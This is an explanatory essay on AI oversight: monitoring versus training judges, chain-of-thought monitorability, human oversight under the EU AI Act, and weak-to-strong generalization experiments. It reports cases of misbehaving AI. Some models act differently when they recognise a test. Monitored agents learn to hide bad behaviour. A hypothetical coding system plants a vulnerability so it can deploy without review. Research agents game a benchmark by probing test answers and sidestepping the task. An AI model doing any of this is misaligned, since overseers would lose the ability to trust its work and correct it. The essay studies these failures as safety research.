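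In 2016, Amodei and colleagues already treated checking potentially unsafe actions as a scalable oversight problem. Such checks are much closer to monitoring than to supplying rewards.

### The case for including evaluation and monitoring

An agent may still need monitoring after excellent training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that a limited amount of resource-intensive oversight will probably keep an AI system from causing harm in the average case, but may not prevent rare failures. An agent may encounter a situation unlike any in its training. It might also behave well only until it sees convincing evidence that it is no longer in training.

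The capability gap also affects all three uses. A reviewer who can't follow the mathematics behind a new encryption routine can't correctly reward it, judge it in a release test, or decide whether to block it. Help with understanding the mathematics would be useful in each case. Shlegeris's proposal to compare oversight techniques by quality and cost also applies to all three uses, though the cheapest good technique may differ between them.

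The main objection to the broad meaning is that a single name makes it easy to forget that training, monitoring and evaluation make different demands on a judge. A training judge must give verdicts that stay reliable while the model learns from them. A monitor must be quick enough to stop an action, and can't raise so many false alarms that people ignore it. A release test needs fewer verdicts, but its results must hold outside the test.

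That last requirement is difficult to meet because models sometimes recognise tests. In one study, OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect models to behave best when they recognise a test. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models, though they were less reliable for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

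The broad meaning seems to describe the shared difficulty better, because the reviewer needs the same understanding in each case. The objection still applies to claims that a method works, because evidence that a judge is accurate on a fixed set of changes doesn't show that a company can safely train on its verdicts.

### What training does to a judge's mistakes

Suppose a coding agent can either make a serious attempt at a task, which works 70% of the time, or write a fake that contains only the expected test answers. At the start of training, 95% of its changes are serious attempts and 5% are fakes. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the judge approves a change and 0 otherwise.

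A judge that makes random mistakes in 5% of cases, whatever the change looks like, approves 95% of working changes and 5% of the rest. A serious attempt that works 70% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68 on average, and a fake earns 0.05, so training pushes the agent strongly towards serious attempts. If the judge makes random mistakes at a rate of e, the difference in average reward between working and broken code shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e, which is still 0.9 when e is 5%. The agent may need more examples to learn, but these errors don't change which behaviour training favours.

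Another judge might be right about every serious attempt but mistake every fake for working code. At the start, this judge is also wrong 5% of the time. But a serious attempt earns 0.70 on average and a fake earns 1, so training favours fakes.

For a simple model of what happens next, suppose that each round of training multiplies the share of each approach by its average reward, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%:

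| Training rounds | Fakes | Changes the judge approves | Changes that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 90% | 24% |
| 20 | 98.5% | 99.5% | 1% |

Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it moves in the same direction. The judge's error rate rises from 5% to 98.5%, even though its standards never change, because the agent produces more and more of the one thing the judge gets wrong. Anyone who looked only at the rewards would think training was going very well. With the random judge, fakes would fall below 0.4% after one round.

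The researchers at Google DeepMind also argue that a judge deliberately enabling a particular bad behaviour in an AI system would have to overlook it reliably. If the judge flagged the behaviour half the time, those flags would probably be enough to train the behaviour away, or to expose the system once it was in use.

In monitoring, the agent doesn't usually learn from the verdicts, so its share of fakes would stay at 5%. Systematic errors can still be dangerous, because a misaligned agent that knows what a monitor misses could deliberately exploit it. But the agent wouldn't have had thousands of rounds of training in which to learn what the monitor misses.

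### Keeping some checks out of training

When bad behaviour disappears during training, either the model has stopped behaving badly or it has learned to hide what it does. The judge that supplied the rewards can't tell which, because it is the judge the model would have learned to deceive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore recommends, as a general rule, checking a model with different techniques from those used to train it. It adds, in the caption to its overview diagram, that monitoring a model during training is useful, but that rewarding the model according to the monitor may lead it to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it.

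Training agents on a test can make the test useless as evidence. Suppose a sound agent passes a test 95% of the time, and an agent that plants vulnerabilities passes 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the agent is sound by 9.5. If the developer trains its agents on that test until those that plant vulnerabilities also pass 95% of the time, scores improve but a pass no longer changes those odds.

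The best-known candidate for a protected check is the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they act or answer. For example, a coding agent might write in its reasoning that it can't make a feature work and will copy in the test answers instead. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this reasoning may contain information that training has explicitly rewarded the model for keeping out of its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. If developers also reward the reasoning for looking good, they create an incentive to leave the intention out of the reasoning too.

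OpenAI included this separation between graders and monitors in the reinforcement learning guidelines it published on September 29, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitors that read it. It also recommends live monitoring of agents during training.

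Developers can break the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had accidentally seen chains of thought in some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI examined whether this had made the models' reasoning harder to monitor and presented evidence that it had not. The reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. Still, the accident shows that developers have to verify the separation rather than assume it.

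Hiding a model's reasoning from graders may not fully protect it, since rewards for outputs can also affect how the model reasons. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the frontier scales of the time caused no meaningful loss of monitorability. That is encouraging, but developers need to repeat the test as they scale up training.

A check can lose some of its value even if nobody uses it as a reward. If developers save several versions of a model during training and release the one that raises the fewest flags, they may pick the one that hides its behaviour best. The Google DeepMind researchers acknowledge this risk but expect the effect to be small in practice, and smaller than the benefit of using the monitor's information. This seems plausible when developers choose between only a few versions, because that favours evasion much less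 strongly than training on the check's verdicts does.

The risk from repeated choices can still add up. If ten unrelated bad agents each have a 10% chance of passing a test, there is about a 65% chance that at least one passes. Versions of a single model are related, so this overstates the risk for them. But OpenAI hopes to train further models from the base of the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra. If it keeps adjusting them until one passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, a pass will be weaker evidence than it would have been at the first attempt. OpenAI's other work offers a partial solution, using auditing agents that keep changing the tasks to find new kinds of misbehavior.

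Keeping a check out of training also has a drawback. Suppose only one judge can detect one kind of vulnerability. If the company uses that judge in training, the agent may learn to avoid the vulnerability or to disguise it, and the company will struggle to tell which. If the company saves the judge for release tests, it can find out that an agent writes vulnerable code, but it has no good way to teach the agent not to. Google DeepMind's researchers suggest using failures found in monitoring to improve the judges used in training. That seems sensible, but once those failures have been used in training, the company needs new ones to test whether the agent applies what it learned to other cases.

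Separating evaluation from monitoring matters less. The same researchers consider it generally fine to use one technique for both, because neither use normally trains the model to get past it.

### Ninety-five catches and 49,995 false alarms

A judge can be good enough for training and still be a poor monitor. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions in a year, of which 100 are harmful. A judge catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

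The monitor catches 95 harmful actions and misses 5. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 harmless actions, which is 49,995 false alarms, so only about 1 flag in 527 is for a harmful action. The 5,000 expert hours from the earlier example would allow six minutes for each flag, which may well be too little to recognise a subtle vulnerability. If the company blocked every flagged action without reviewing it, it would disrupt its agents about 50,000 times to stop 95 harmful actions.

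In training, the same error rates would do much less damage as long as the errors were random, because the agent would still receive far more reward for harmless actions than for harmful ones.

The judge would also do badly in an evaluation that simply counted flags during ordinary work to find out whether an agent was ever harmful. In a million actions, a completely harmless agent would produce about 50,000 flags, and the agent with 100 harmful actions would produce about 50,090. If the errors were independent, chance alone would typically move the count by about 220, so the company could not reliably tell the two agents apart. It would learn more from tests designed to provoke harmful actions.

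Raising the monitor's detection rate would hardly help, because the main problem is false alarms. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless action in 10,500. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes a sequence of judges instead. The first takes few resources to run and flags actions broadly, and more careful, resource-intensive judges examine what it flags. If a second judge caught 95% of the harmful actions that reached it and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would pass on about 90 harmful actions and 500 false alarms. The experts could then spend more than eight hours on each flagged action.

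This calculation assumes that the judges make unrelated mistakes, but both may flag the same harmless action or miss the same clever attack. The company would also miss about 5 more harmful actions at the second step, in return for a workload that its experts can manage.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the response to a flag. Shutting down an agent is disruptive, so Google DeepMind's researchers would want extremely precise flags before doing it automatically, and they think an audit is usually the better response. Replacing a suspicious action with one from a more trusted system is less disruptive, but it is not always safe. For instance, blocking the next action of an automated system that is steering a vehicle doesn't keep the vehicle on the road.

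### "Human oversight" in law and human-factors research

"Human oversight" has a separate meaning in regulation and in human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines. There, it usually means people supervising AI systems in use. These systems may be much less capable than their supervisors but still need supervision because they sometimes make serious mistakes.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act uses the term in this way. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces its text. The article requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system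 safely, for instance with a stop button. The article also mentions *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For certain systems that identify people, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general definition, developed by participants in a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when necessary. They may have technical help, and organisations may share the work. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

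Gaube and colleagues' definition of human oversight covers more than checking each output as it appears. In a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans, it includes a radiologist who corrects an error in one patient's report, a system designer who notices accuracy drifting over many patients and retrains the system, and a compliance officer who orders retraining in response to patient reports. Supervision of a system in use can therefore lead back to training. But a person decides to retrain the system after seeing a problem, and the definition doesn't require each of that person's judgements to become a training signal.

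The same arrangement can therefore count as oversight in one field but not the other. If a company has a trusted AI model review every change its coding agent makes, Overman and Bayati could call this scalable oversight. It would meet the Dagstuhl definition only if the company also gave people the job of monitoring the system and the power to intervene. Conversely, a person who checks a simple automated system for obvious errors may provide good human oversight without facing any capability gap.

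Research on human oversight also gives more attention to the conditions in which people work. Langer and colleagues point out that an auditor could use a checklist to confirm that a reviewer has had training and that a stop button exists. This check would be cheap, but it wouldn't show that the reviewer notices errors. A better test would measure how many errors reviewers caught while supervising the system for a set time, and whether they intervened correctly. It would cost more, and the results might not apply to another workplace. The reviewer with half an hour for a change and forty more waiting might satisfy the checklist and still miss the vulnerability. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

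## Google DeepMind's term "amplified oversight"

Google DeepMind's safety researchers define "amplified oversight" by its goal in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They want a person's feedback on an AI system's output to be as good as it could be if that person understood every reason why the system produced the output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision. Most other definitions of oversight leave open how good a verdict has to be.

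Nobody has to meet those conditions in practice. Suppose a second AI system points a code reviewer to one fatal line in a change of 3,000 lines, and the reviewer rejects the change without understanding the rest of it. A fully informed person would also have rejected it, so the oversight succeeded by this definition.

### From informed oversight to a single verdict

The definition is a cut-down version of a principle the researchers call *informed oversight*, and that principle depends on how they define misalignment. They call a system misaligned when it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that its designers would not endorse. Intrinsic reasons are present in the system or its training, and the system could in principle predict them. If a system jokes about death to a user at a funeral without having been told about the funeral, the harm comes from outside circumstances, and the researchers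 would call the joke a mistake rather than misalignment.

If the reasons for misaligned behaviour always lie inside the system, overseers could rule out misalignment by finding out everything the system "knew" when it produced its outputs and always judging correctly whether to endorse those outputs. "Knew" has a very broad sense here that includes habits the system picked up in training and cannot report, much as people have biases they are unaware of.

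Amplified oversight requires good feedback only on a single input and the output it led to, so it doesn't guarantee anything about what the system would do with other inputs. The researchers describe this as a reduction in ambition. They don't mention that the standard of judgement is also lower than in informed oversight. Informed oversight requires endorsements to be correct, whereas amplified oversight requires only the best judgement a person could make with full understanding and unlimited reflection. If people would get a question wrong even under those conditions, feedback that repeats their error still meets the definition.

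Understanding helps a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to spot a hidden vulnerability, while reflection helps a tired rater who may have all the necessary information but still prefers the longer of two answers because it is longer. Reward models tend to favour longer answers, and the researchers suggest that raters' habits may be part of the cause. They propose avoiding situations in which people are badly biased, or modelling the bias and correcting for it.

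### A contract of several thousand pages

The paper illustrates amplified oversight with an AI system that writes legal contracts. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that a contract of several thousand pages did what the client wanted, so even one verdict would be prohibitively expensive. But a second system that specialises in finding flaws could point to a few lines, and a person could quickly judge whether they went against the client's intentions.

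The lawyers in this example are competent but slow. Amplified oversight therefore covers some problems of time as well as ability, as long as the problem is how long it takes to reach one good verdict.

This works well for a flaw that fits into a few lines. A missing clause or a slight bias towards the other party on every page would be harder to show. If the second system reports nothing, the client still has to decide whether the contract is sound or the search was poor.

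In debate, the researchers' main example of amplified oversight, the critic wins by exposing flaws, so it has a reason to search hard for them. Both debaters are copies of one system, so if one writes something it knows to be wrong, the other can probably recognise the error and give the judge some of what the system knew. A dishonest debater might still give inconsistent answers in different lines of argument. One remedy is *cross-examination*, in which a debater erases its opponent's memory of the debate and asks it directly whether a claim is true.

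*Obfuscated arguments* are harder to deal with. Suppose a debater defends the contract with a 200-step argument in which one step is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only guess, with a 1 in 200 chance of being right. Researchers are still studying whether changing the rules of debate can prevent this.

### What the term leaves out

Amplified oversight is unnecessary if a program can verify the output, as with a Lean proof, or if people can easily demonstrate the behaviour they want. The paper introduces methods for other cases, starting with the easiest. Ordinary ratings are enough when people can recognise good work unaided. AI critiques help when they can't, and debate is for cases where they also can't tell whether the critique is right.

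The term also covers only one of the paper's two sources of misalignment, *specification gaming*, in which the reward or the training data favours behaviour that the designers did not want. In the other, *goal misgeneralization*, the system learns a goal that fits all its training but leads to unwanted behaviour in new situations. One of the paper's scenarios contains both. Developers reward a coding system according to how many of its changes they deploy, and it learns to take shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Better reviews would discourage this specification gaming. But the system has also adopted the goal of getting changes deployed, instead of the goal of writing good code. Once the developers give it more permissions and less oversight, it plants a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review.

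Accurate reviews during training might not have prevented this, because a system with either goal would write good code if its reviewers caught everything. Rare inputs can cause a similar problem. If a system misbehaves on one input in a million and its developers train it on 100,000 inputs, they have about a 90% chance of never seeing the misbehaviour, even if they judge every output correctly. The researchers assign this problem to *robust training*, which looks for inputs on which the system might fail.

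The paper also treats making the most of a limited number of verdicts as a separate task, which it covers under guiding model behaviour. It describes a fixed supervision budget, which might be money for human raters or computing power for AI raters. A developer can use a reward model to make the budget go further, or get more information from each verdict. A choice between two answers carries at most about one bit of information, however long the rater thought about it, while a written critique can carry far more.

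The researchers expect amplified oversight to cost too much to use on every action, even if it works, so they would leave most of the checking to cheaper AI judges. In discussing monitoring, they call this "efficient and scalable oversight". They also distinguish the two by noting that a cheap judge may ask for further guidance in difficult cases, while amplified oversight has to reach a verdict.

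The cleaning robot of 2016 would therefore fall almost entirely outside the term, since its user can already judge whether the office is clean.

In Filan's podcast interview *45 - Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Albanie, a co-author of the paper, divides the work into getting very good labels, using them to train the model, and making sure the training generalises well. He expects the labels to be extraordinarily expensive, so he wants to use them efficiently. Filan objects that the second and third parts seem to overlap, since both are about how to train, and Albanie accepts this. The first part, which amplified oversight covers, is more clearly separate from the other two.

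### Whether it is a synonym for "scalable oversight"

Google DeepMind's researchers use "amplified oversight" and "scalable oversight" for the same work. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues wrote in a 2024 blog post that amplified oversight is "also called" scalable oversight, and Bridgers gave a talk about the same project under the title *Scalable Oversight*. When Filan asked whether the two terms meant the same thing, Albanie replied that people had used "scalable oversight" for many things, and that his team's usage was similar to that of Bowman and colleagues.

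Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) give a more specific reason for the new name in a footnote to *Human-AI Complementarity*. They use it because "scalable oversight" can also mean scaling oversight across a large number of inputs. The word "amplified" recalls iterated amplification, the method of Christiano and colleagues, but neither explanation mentions it. The 2025 definition paper lists iterated amplification as one method among several, so any link between the names is a guess.

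Renaming the term left some of the old confusion in place. Jain and colleagues cite Amodei and colleagues (2016) when they introduce amplified oversight as the use of AI to assist human evaluation. But the problem described in the 2016 paper was mainly the cost of human evaluation, which is much closer to the meaning the new name was supposed to exclude.

As names for a field of research, "amplified oversight" and "scalable oversight" are near-synonyms. The blog post defines amplified oversight loosely, as work on techniques that use AI to amplify people's ability to oversee increasingly powerful systems. The 2025 definition is narrower than both this one and several definitions of scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues ask for reliable supervision, but do not limit it to single outputs or specify what an ideal overseer would understand. Overman and Bayati allow all the overseers to be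 AI systems. The Google DeepMind researchers write that amplified oversight generally keeps people involved to ensure that their values are upheld, although people may delegate some judgements as they come to trust the AI more. They also treat weak-to-strong generalization as a way to avoid having to improve human oversight.

A cheap AI judge that reviewed all 50,000 of the company's code changes would address the 2016 problem of scalable oversight, but it would count as amplified oversight only if it helped people reach better verdicts on individual changes.

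### A test on fact-checking

Jain and colleagues tested ways of combining human and AI judgement to decide whether sentences were accurate. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's AI model, had given to real users, and took the majority vote of three trained fact-checkers as the ground truth. They recruited the human raters through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and did not select them for fact-checking skill.

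The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict among the correctly formatted attempts, and its confidence was the share of those attempts that gave that verdict.

The AI rater judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of several people was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts there gained about 30 correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain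 was statistically significant, but the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so it might be smaller on new ones.

They also tried nine forms of AI assistance, each with a separate group of raters, and a tenth group worked without help. The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 sentences in three of these groups:

| What the raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
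|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for unassisted raters, but 67.3% fits the breakdown.

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts relied on them too much, doing much better than unassisted raters when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score but without reasoning also caused over-reliance. Search results with quotations were the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy, and they did not make raters less accurate when the AI was wrong.

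In a version of debate, raters saw two AI reports that argued for opposite verdicts. They did not over-rely on the AI, but their accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without help. This result is only weak evidence against debate, because the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides and the raters had a lot of text to read. A cash bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on the AI's verdicts.

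In a further round, the majority verdict of raters who saw quotations was right about 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these verdicts with the AI's raised accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. Some of this gain may have come from practice, since raters from earlier rounds could take part again. By a later round, unassisted individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Quotations then made no significant difference, and showing raters the AI's full report, with its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. Developers would therefore have to keep testing their assistance as raters gain experience.

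The study fits the blog post's loose definition better than the strict one. The AI judged about 85% of the sentences alone and left the uncertain ones to people, much like a cheap judge that requests guidance. The 2025 definition paper also lists this kind of delegation under amplified oversight, so it does not apply its own definition strictly. The assistant gathered evidence about whether a sentence was true, which may reveal little about why Gemini wrote it.

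The results also show a problem with using explanations to approach the ideal in the definition. That ideal is an overseer who understands an AI system's reasons and then reflects on them without limit. The actual raters had limited time, and seeing more of the assistant's reasoning often led them to accept its mistakes.

### Reasons that nobody can put into words

Most methods of amplified oversight depend on AI systems explaining or defending what they do. But a system may act on statistical correlations in a large dataset, or on a concept it learned from experience that has no short description in ordinary language. The Google DeepMind researchers count these as intrinsic reasons. They write that amplified oversight should account for such reasons even if nobody can make them explicit, but they don't explain how debate or critiques could do so.

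Suppose an agent that runs a company's servers wants to shut one down for an hour because it has detected a faint pattern across thousands of log entries that has usually come before a crash. It can't describe the pattern. A person who fully understood its reason would approve, but an actual overseer would hear no reason and refuse. In a debate, the opponent could win by pointing out that the agent has no argument. Training on such verdicts would teach the agent to ignore a sound hunch or to invent a convincing explanation for it. The invented explanation would be worse, because overseers would then approve its requests for false reasons.

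A reason that nobody can state may also be a bad one. A lending system might reject applicants partly because of their ethnicity, through many small correlations, while its explanations mention only income and debt. A critic trained on the same data might not notice. The researchers point out that even when a model can't express a factor in words, it may be possible to train a *probe*, a small model that detects the factor from the larger model's internal activity. An overseer could then learn that ethnicity affected a decision without learning exactly how. But someone must first think to look for that factor, and the researchers acknowledged in 2025 that the study of models' internal workings had not yet given overseers this kind of help.

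The server agent could earn trust through its record. If the company ignored 100 of its unexplained warnings as a test and 90 crashes followed, an overseer would have good grounds to act on the next warning. This only works when people can eventually observe the outcome. The record also gives only an average over many warnings, whereas the definition requires the right verdict on the particular warning being judged. And an agent that wanted to deceive its overseers could give 100 honest warnings first to gain their trust.

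The definition is unclear in this case, because a person who could hold thousands of correlations in mind would be so unlike anyone we know that it is hard to say what they would decide. A more workable reading is that the person knows the facts about the reason that matter for the decision, such as how reliable the pattern is and whether it depends on anything objectionable. On that reading, a probe or a record of past warnings could contribute to amplified oversight without explaining the system's reasoning to anyone.

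## Weak-to-strong supervision, weak-to-strong generalization and superalignment

Debate, critiques and search results are all meant to improve the verdicts that a model learns from. Weak-to-strong researchers study what happens if the verdicts stay bad, as with the coding agent that learned from a novice's verdicts. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a small language model as the novice.

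### Training a large model on a small model's answers

The researchers wanted to know how well people could supervise systems far more capable than themselves, but had no such systems to study. They did have small and large models, and tasks with known answers. Their experiment works roughly as follows:

1. They split a set of questions in half and train a small model on the first half, using the correct answers. This model is the *weak supervisor*.
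2. The supervisor answers the questions in the second half. Its answers, some of them wrong, are the *weak labels*.
3. They train a much larger model, the *strong student*, on the weak labels.
4. They train another copy of the large model on the correct answers to the same kind of questions. Its score is the *ceiling*, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task at all.

All three models then take the same test, which the researchers score against ground truth.

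The models came from the GPT-4 family and had been trained only to predict text. This training used about ten million times as much computing power for the largest model as for the smallest.

A student that only reproduced its supervisor's labels would be no better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do better because a large model may already represent the relevant concepts before anyone trains it on the task. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels would then only need to draw out an ability the model already has.

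The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures how far this succeeds:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 78% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 18 of a possible 30 percentage points, so its PGR is 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

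### Good results on language tasks, poor ones on reward models

Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. For the language tasks, they turned 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes-or-no questions. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. In the reward-modelling task, it had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person had preferred.

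| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | A simple change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even across very large gaps, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 across some small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations |

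Student models almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants. The researchers concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

Larger students recovered more of the performance gap on the language tasks but less on chess, so neither trend alone reliably predicts what happens as the capability gap grows. Beating the supervisor can also be an easy standard to meet. In some chess experiments, a student with a much weaker supervisor did worse than the same large model with no training on puzzles.

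The most effective change was an extra training term that encourages the student to disagree with its supervisor when the student is confident. Suppose the supervisor gives a 40% probability that an answer is correct, and the student gives 80%. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 40%. The new method rounds the student's estimate up to 100% and mixes it with the supervisor's. With a weight of 0.75 on the student, the target becomes 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 100% = 85%, so training moves the student further from the supervisor's estimate.

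For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), GPT-4 trained this way with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. But the method also strengthens the student's confident mistakes, and for smaller students it was slightly worse than ordinary training. The method relies on knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes", which the researchers had arranged to be half. That makes it hard to apply to open-ended work such as writing code.

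In *bootstrapping*, a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which supervises a larger one still. This helped in chess, where small gaps between models were much easier to cross than big ones, but it did little for the language tasks and nothing for reward modelling. None of the methods worked in every setting.

### Which mistakes a student copies

A supervisor's random and systematic mistakes affect a student differently, as with the random judge and the judge that approved every fake. No rule predicts random mistakes, so the student's best way to match the labels is to answer correctly. But if the supervisor gets every question with a double negative wrong and no others, the student can match every label by learning the same mistake.

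Burns and colleagues tested both cases. When they flipped correct labels at random, students became much more accurate than their labels. When they built a supervisor whose answers the student could reproduce exactly, the student hardly improved on it. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's verdict to each question, so the student only had to repeat it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

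Real weak models were somewhere in between. Students copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose and then fell before the student had seen all of the labels once. More surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that large models may find it hard to fit the mistakes of smaller models, at least with limited data. Much of the success on language tasks may depend on this difficulty.

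### Small models are not people

These results may not carry over to human supervisors, mainly because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say. Those models learn from vast amounts of human writing, whereas nobody had trained the students in these experiments to predict small models. A superhuman model might therefore easily give the answer its supervisor would give, including any mistakes. Burns and colleagues list this as one of the ways their analogy fails.

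They also point out that the students had probably seen human-level answers to similar questions during pretraining. No such text exists for superhuman work, so a model's superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out. Both problems would make the results look too good.

An experiment with images partly addresses the second one. AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled pictures for two newer models that had been trained on unlabelled images. AlexNet's labels were right 56.6% of the time. The stronger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42, so weak labels can draw out some knowledge that a model learned without labels. The task was still ordinary image recognition, which people do well.

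Two further differences are harder to test. Human errors may be unlike those of small models, and nobody knows how developers will build superhuman systems. The researchers propose having third graders label data for a strong model to check whether people and small models give similar results.

The study also evaluated the reward models only by their accuracy on a fixed test. It did not train anything on their scores, so it does not show whether doing so would be safe.

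Developers can't compare results with a ceiling when they use the method for its real purpose, because they then have no correct answers. Jan Leike, a co-author, calls this a "leap of faith on generalization" in his essay *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, and writes that he is not a fan of it. A superhuman model would probably understand which tasks its developers could not check, so those tasks would be a natural place for it to turn on them. Some evidence supports a milder version of this worry. According to a later paper on weak critics, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that strong models can satisfy weak supervision on prompts that the supervisor understands and remain misaligned on prompts that it doesn't.

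### Later experiments, and a PGR of 0.97

Follow-up work uses newer models and mostly studies preferences. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when the two models were closer in size. A model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, gained more from a 7-billion-parameter supervisor than from one with 1.5 billion. Pairing two models of the same size hardly counts as weak-to-strong, but the trend matches the earlier chess results. Larger students also seemed to make better use of weak preferences.

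In some cases weak labels have done better than human ones. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on 30% of a set of human preferences. That model labelled the rest, and the researchers used its labels to train models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. An automatic preference model then compared each trained model's answers with those of its earlier version. On average, it favoured the trained model 53.9% of the time with the original human labels, 55.8% with ordinary weak labels and 56.6% with the paper's method, which accounts for the small model's confidence.

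That result suggests that human preferences are not always a good ceiling. The small model may have smoothed out some of the disagreement between people. But the final judge was also an AI model and might share the small model's preferences. The small model had also learned from human choices.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic in April 2026, compared people and AI agents by the PGR their methods reached. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. On a dataset of preferences between chat answers, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

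One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, corrects the supervisor's labels before the student learns from them. Suppose the supervisor labels answer A as better, and its labels are right about 70% of the time on comparisons of this kind. Before training, the large model assigns B an 80% chance of being better. The odds in favour of A are then (0.2/0.8) × (0.7/0.3), or about 0.58, which is a probability of 37%, so the student learns from a label that leans towards B. If the large model had assigned each answer a 50% chance, the correction would have left A at 70%.

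The 0.97 figure probably overstates what the agents achieved. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out the correct answer to a test question by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. On a coding dataset, agents ran the programs that the student was supposed to judge, which made both the supervisor and the student irrelevant. Anthropic's announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), explains that the team detected and disqualified such entries. But Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods.

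Results on other data are therefore better evidence. The agents' best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human-tuned result was about half as high. Their second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried an idea from the agents on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The announcement describes that idea as the agents' most effective method, while Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78. They found that the large model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels, and suspect that a better way of eliciting them would help.

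### What "weak-to-strong" can refer to

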